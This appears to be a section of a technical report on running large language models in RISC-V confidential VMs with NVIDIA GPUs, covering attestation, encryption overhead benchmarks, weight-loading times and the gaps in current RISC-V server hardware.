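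QEMU already has some of the parts for a similar RISC-V test. It can emulate a RISC-V IOMMU, as described in *RISC-V IOMMU support for RISC-V machines*, and connect an emulated storage device to a server that answers SPDM requests. Developers would still have to add the IO-MPT, implement the CoVE-IO calls in a TSM, and connect that TSM to Linux's common device code.

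## Whether a large AI model could run this way

No one has yet published a test of a RISC-V confidential VM using an accelerator directly. Intel servers provide a standard for comparison, since engineers have already used them to run models with hundreds of billions of weights in one confidential VM with up to eight NVIDIA GPUs.

### What a large model needs

The 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples takes up 140 GB. It fits on a single NVIDIA B200, a data-centre GPU with 183 GB of usable memory, and leaves 43 GB for the server's working data. At about one byte per weight, Qwen3.5-397B needs at least three B200s just to hold its 397 billion weights.

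GPUs that share a model exchange intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads or writes. NVIDIA's GPUs send these results over a dedicated connection called NVLink. An attacker who could read and change this traffic might learn about the prompts or alter the answers, so the links between GPUs and the link to the processor need encryption.

The weights also pass through the host's memory on their way to the GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements*, the host checks its processor's isolation technology, secure boot, IOMMU, memory encryption and GPU firmware before a confidential VM starts. The document's example server has eight GPUs and about 1.5 TB of memory. The model's owner needs attestation that covers the processor and every GPU, because one unprotected GPU would expose the weights it holds.

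A watermark can help an owner recognise a stolen model but cannot stop the theft, and homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is far too slow for large models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compares such methods and argues that TEEs are the only practical option today.

### Intel TDX with NVIDIA GPUs

An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode needs a confidential VM to run its driver. The driver and the GPU agree on encryption keys through SPDM, the authentication protocol that CoVE-IO also uses. To send data, the driver encrypts it and puts it in a bounce buffer. The GPU then copies the data and decrypts it, so this method works without TDISP.

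The B200 belongs to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which NVIDIA says can also encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. The older Hopper generation has a multi-GPU mode that protects the PCI Express links but leaves NVLink unencrypted.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026) measures how this protection affects performance. Asad and Grunseid, who both work at the company Confidential.ai, used an Intel server with eight B200s. They ran each test with and without the protection, keeping the disks, model files and GPUs the same.

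| Model and task | GPUs | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 1 | 34% to 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified serving software | 1 | About 1%, 6.5% at worst |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 8 | About 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, prompts of 4,000 tokens | 8 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, prompts of 32,000 tokens | 8 | 2% |
| Training a model with 41 billion weights | 8 | 13% more time per step |

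Much of the overhead comes from the commands the processor sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds (185 × 12 microseconds). The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds per step, from 4.51 to 6.79. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and submitting them as a single unit.

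The standard software also left the GPU idle while copying each new token back through the bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid moved that copying to a separate thread, which restored normal speed on one GPU.

With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software cannot remove. It cut the bandwidth between GPUs by 10% to 18%. Most of the delay occurs while the model reads the prompt, so a longer answer spreads it over more tokens. On eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% of its throughput with answers of 256 tokens but only about 3% with answers of 2,048.

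The low figures depend on this tuning. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (*ENCLAVEX*, 2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on one H200, a Hopper GPU, with Intel TDX. They lost 63% of throughput with one request at a time and 35% with batches of 64. A small model finishes each step quickly, so fixed delays take up a larger share of its time.

### One decision from two attestation reports

Schambach and colleagues also built a service that checks the processor and the GPU before it releases any keys. The service runs in its own TEE, and the procedure works as follows:

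1. The owner attests the service and gives it a policy that lists the acceptable software.
2. The confidential VM boots and obtains a report of its firmware and guest kernel, which the processor's trusted components sign.
3. A module in the guest kernel has the GPU attested. The GPU signs its own report, and a verifier compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.
4. The service checks both reports and issues a signing key to the VM.
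5. The kernel module hashes the model server's program and signs the hash.
6. If the hash satisfies the policy, the service sends the keys that decrypt the weights.

The last two steps guard against the cluster administrator, who may be able to run commands inside the confidential VM through management software. Attesting only the VM would not stop the administrator from requesting the keys.

A RISC-V version could replace the Intel report with CoVE's chain of certificates and keep most of the rest. But the owner would still depend on NVIDIA for the GPU's certificates and reference values.

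### Closed firmware and plaintext in the GPU

Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not audit the security. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied the security of the scheme on a single H100 with AMD processors. NVIDIA publishes only general descriptions and keeps most of the relevant firmware closed, so the team had to infer much of the design by intercepting messages between the drivers and the GPU and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents.

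Data travels between the processor and the GPU along several paths, each with its own format and method of transfer, because NVIDIA wanted existing programs to keep working. Having several paths gives attackers more places to look for a mistake and makes it harder for anyone outside NVIDIA to judge whether the whole system is secure.

The GPU's protection also depends on the confidential VM, which holds the weights before they reach the GPU and can configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite many published attacks on AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs. An attacker who breaks into the VM does not need to defeat the GPU's defences.

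Gu and colleagues explain that the weights must be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU computes, although Asad and Grunseid describe them as encrypted even there. To protect them, the GPU relies on access controls and on having its memory in the same package as its processor. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package and probe that memory. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but an operator who has the machine in its building could try.

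These reservations are serious, but none makes an unprotected server preferable. They also apply to any RISC-V host that uses the same GPUs.

### Loading 140 GB of weights

The bounce buffer causes the most delay when a server loads a model. Asad and Grunseid give two rates for copying data to a GPU in confidential mode, about 10 GB/s and 3.5 GB/s, which may reflect different test conditions. Without confidential mode, the GPU read data directly from host memory at 51.6 GB/s.

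| Method | Rate | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted bounce buffer, slower rate | 3.5 GB/s | 40 seconds |
| Encrypted bounce buffer, faster rate | 10 GB/s | 14 seconds |
| Direct DMA without encryption | 51.6 GB/s | 2.7 seconds |

The last row is a best case for TDISP rather than a measurement of it, because hardware would still have to encrypt the link. The hardware and driver support for this was not yet shipping in June 2026 on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested.

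A 40-second delay at start-up hardly matters for a model server that runs for weeks. The network may be slower anyway, since a 25-gigabit connection carries at most about 3.1 GB/s and needs 45 seconds to deliver the same weights. With several GPUs, the copying can run in parallel because each GPU has its own encrypted session. Four GPUs that each received 35 GB at 10 GB/s would finish in 3.5 seconds.

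If the weights stayed in host memory and the GPU fetched them as needed, a model that uses all its weights for every token would take at least 14 seconds for each step of text generation at the faster rate. Asad and Grunseid therefore advise keeping the weights on the GPU.

A RISC-V host might load the weights more slowly, because software on the processor does the encryption. Each GPU's session uses only about one core at a time. One of the Intel cores could encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s, using special instructions. If a RISC-V core encrypted 1 GB/s, loading 140 GB onto one GPU would take 140 seconds, which would still be tolerable for a long-running server.

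### Neural networks on RISC-V processors

Lee and colleagues ran nine image-recognition networks in Keystone enclaves, which is the most direct evidence for RISC-V. The table compares three of these networks with the model in the loading example.

| Model | Weights | Program file | Memory used |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 62,000 | 0.4 MB | 2 MB |
| Densenet | 8.1 million | 32 MB | 570 MB |
| Wideresnet | 36.5 million | 140 MB | 384 MB |
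| Example language model | 70 billion | – | At least 140 GB |

LeNet ran 3.1% faster in the enclave than on ordinary Linux, because Keystone had loaded the whole program in advance and avoided page faults. Densenet had the largest slowdown, 7.35%. Lee and colleagues also trained a tiny network in an enclave that used the seL4 kernel, and training took 0.36% longer than on seL4 without Keystone.

Starting the enclaves took much longer. Wideresnet's weights would fill about 146 MB at four bytes each, so its 140 MB program file evidently contained them, and the monitor had to hash them all to start the enclave. At the hashing speed given earlier, 140 MB takes about 72 seconds, and 140 GB would take about 19 hours.

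These tests provide little evidence about a large language model, which has about 1,900 times as many weights as Wideresnet and needs many cores or an accelerator, neither of which Keystone's enclaves used.

No one appears to have published a test of a language model inside a RISC-V enclave. *V-Seek* (2025) reports the speed of language models on an ordinary RISC-V server processor, the Sophon SG2042, without an enclave. After optimisation and with four-bit weights, a model with 8 billion weights generated 4.32 tokens a second, and one with 14 billion generated 2.29. If speed falls in proportion to size, a model with 70 billion weights would generate about 0.46 tokens a second.

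A confidential VM on such a processor could probably serve a small model to a few users who can tolerate slow responses. A commercial service with a large model needs accelerators, so its host must be able to connect to them securely.

### BigSky and the hosts that NVIDIA supports

In August 2026, SiFive (2026) introduced BigSky, which it calls the first enterprise-grade RISC-V server for a standard rack. It has 32 P870-D cores, 256 GB of memory and four PCI Express slots for GPUs and other cards. The cores run at 2 GHz according to the announcement, but at 2.2 GHz according to SiFive's specification page, *BigSky SF-2U870*. SiFive sells it in limited quantities for developing and testing software.

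BigSky can run CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs, so it can host language models on NVIDIA hardware. It also works with ROCm, AMD's equivalent. SiFive and AMD demonstrated a small language model, Gemma4-E2B, on a BigSky server with AMD GPUs, according to ServerNews' *SiFive и AMD займутся оптимизацией ROCm для RISC-V* (2026). The demonstration is not evidence of a confidential mode.

The server complies with the RVA23 standard, which includes the hypervisor extension, so the versions of CoVE that do not need a memory protection table might run on it. The P870-D also has an IOMMU and WorldGuard, according to ServerNews' *SiFive представила первый RISC-V-сервер BigSky SF-2U870* (2026). WorldGuard's fixed assignments might provide enough isolation for a machine that serves a single model.

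However, SiFive's announcement and specification page list no memory protection table, memory encryption or CoVE support. When SiFive announced the P870-D in 2024, it named WorldGuard as the security feature. The design also predates the current draft of the memory protection table, so the chip is unlikely to implement that version. The chip may have features that these documents omit, and other RISC-V servers may offer more. But the documents alone do not give a model's owner enough assurance to send its weights to BigSky.

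At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, NVIDIA described what a RISC-V processor needs to host CUDA. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA RISC-V for NVIDIA GPUs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists RVA23, the RISC-V server specifications, standard firmware tables, and PCI Express features that keep memory consistent and let GPUs exchange data directly. The list does not include confidential computing.

For confidential containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists only AMD processors with SEV-SNP and Intel processors with TDX. NVIDIA is also adding its own Arm processor, Vera. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a rack joins 36 Vera processors and 72 Rubin GPUs in a single protected domain. TechSpot reported that NVIDIA did not offer this kind of protection with Vera's predecessor, Grace.

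A computer that runs CUDA doesn't necessarily support confidential mode, even if NVIDIA makes it. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, which combines an Arm processor with a Blackwell GPU, runs CUDA but does not support confidential computing, according to a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. BigSky's CUDA demonstration therefore does not show that confidential mode would work, which is what the model's owner needs.

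### The case for optimism

A RISC-V host may not need CoVE-IO to match today's Intel system. NVIDIA's current method uses shared memory, and CoVE already lets a TVM share memory with the host. The TVM would run NVIDIA's driver, which would encrypt the weights and put them in the shared memory. NVIDIA would have to port the confidential-computing parts of its driver to RISC-V and test them with a particular server.

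The TSM would also have to let the TVM send commands to the GPU without exiting to the host each time. Frequent exits can reduce throughput, which fell by about half in ACE's web-server test. This approach still looks quicker than waiting for a complete implementation of CoVE-IO.

NVIDIA's rules for confidential containers require all the GPUs on a host to belong to one confidential VM, so each machine serves one customer at a time. Such a machine needs only one large protected region, which would suit simple RISC-V mechanisms such as PMP and ACE's fixed memory boundary.

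The PCI protocols that RISC-V shares with Intel and AMD should help later. Intel's system with NVIDIA GPUs does not yet use one of them, TDISP, so RISC-V is not as far behind in adopting these protocols as it is in finished hardware.

Open specifications and small monitors partly address the criticism by Gu and colleagues, because an owner can inspect the monitor before accepting it. Wilde and colleagues credit ACE with strong guarantees of correctness and isolation, although most of its monitor has not yet been proved correct.

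This openness does not extend to the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that the three processors that manage security inside NVIDIA's GPUs are RISC-V microcontrollers, but NVIDIA keeps their firmware closed. A company that uses an open instruction set does not have to publish the software that runs on it. An owner would therefore have to trust NVIDIA's firmware whether the host came from Intel or SiFive.

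An accelerator on the same chip as the processor would avoid this dependence if its maker published the firmware. It would also need no PCI Express link, and the monitor could control its memory accesses with an IOPMP or a memory protection table. SiFive already licenses processor designs with built-in vector and matrix engines for AI.

Memory speed limits this approach for large models. BigSky uses DDR5-5600 memory, which can carry 44.8 GB per second on each channel (5,600 million × 8 bytes). A chip with eight such channels could read 358 GB/s. Reading 140 GB of weights would take 0.39 seconds, so a model of that size that uses all its weights for every token could complete at most 2.6 steps a second. The server could produce a token for several users in each step, but this would not speed up any one user's response. Smaller models, or models that use only some of their weights for each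 token, would suit the chip better. The weights would also be in separate memory chips, so the owner would need memory encryption.

SiFive's plans lie between these two approaches. In August, the company said it intends to use NVLink Fusion in future machines. This fast connection lets another company's processor share memory with NVIDIA's GPUs. Neither the announcement nor ServeTheHome's report describes a confidential mode for it on RISC-V. ServeTheHome expects RISC-V server processors to be more widely used in perhaps two generations. That leaves time to add confidential computing, but only if chip makers include the memory checks, encryption and root of trust in the designs they are working on now.

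### RISC-V against each demand

| Demand | RISC-V evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Protected space for hundreds of gigabytes of weights | PMP can cover a large range, and the memory protection table can cover a whole server. Keystone ran networks that used up to 570 MB | No published test of a model near 140 GB |
| Several accelerators inside the trust boundary | Composite Enclaves worked with a GPU-style accelerator. BigSky runs CUDA on NVIDIA GPUs | No public CoVE-IO implementation, and no RISC-V host on NVIDIA's list for confidential containers |
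| Encrypted links | Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the links between them. CoVE-IO covers the link to the processor | No public test of an encrypted link between a RISC-V confidential VM and a data-centre GPU |
| Protected host memory | Penglai's prototype encrypts and checks up to 512 GB | BigSky's published specifications list neither memory encryption nor a memory protection table |
| Attestation of the processor and accelerators together | Composite Enclaves links the reports of separate parts, and CoVE defines a certificate chain for the processor side | No joint attestation with a data-centre GPU. The main Keystone and ACE tests lacked a genuine device key |
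| Acceptable speed | Keystone slowed small networks by at most 7.35% | No published speed for a language model in a RISC-V enclave |
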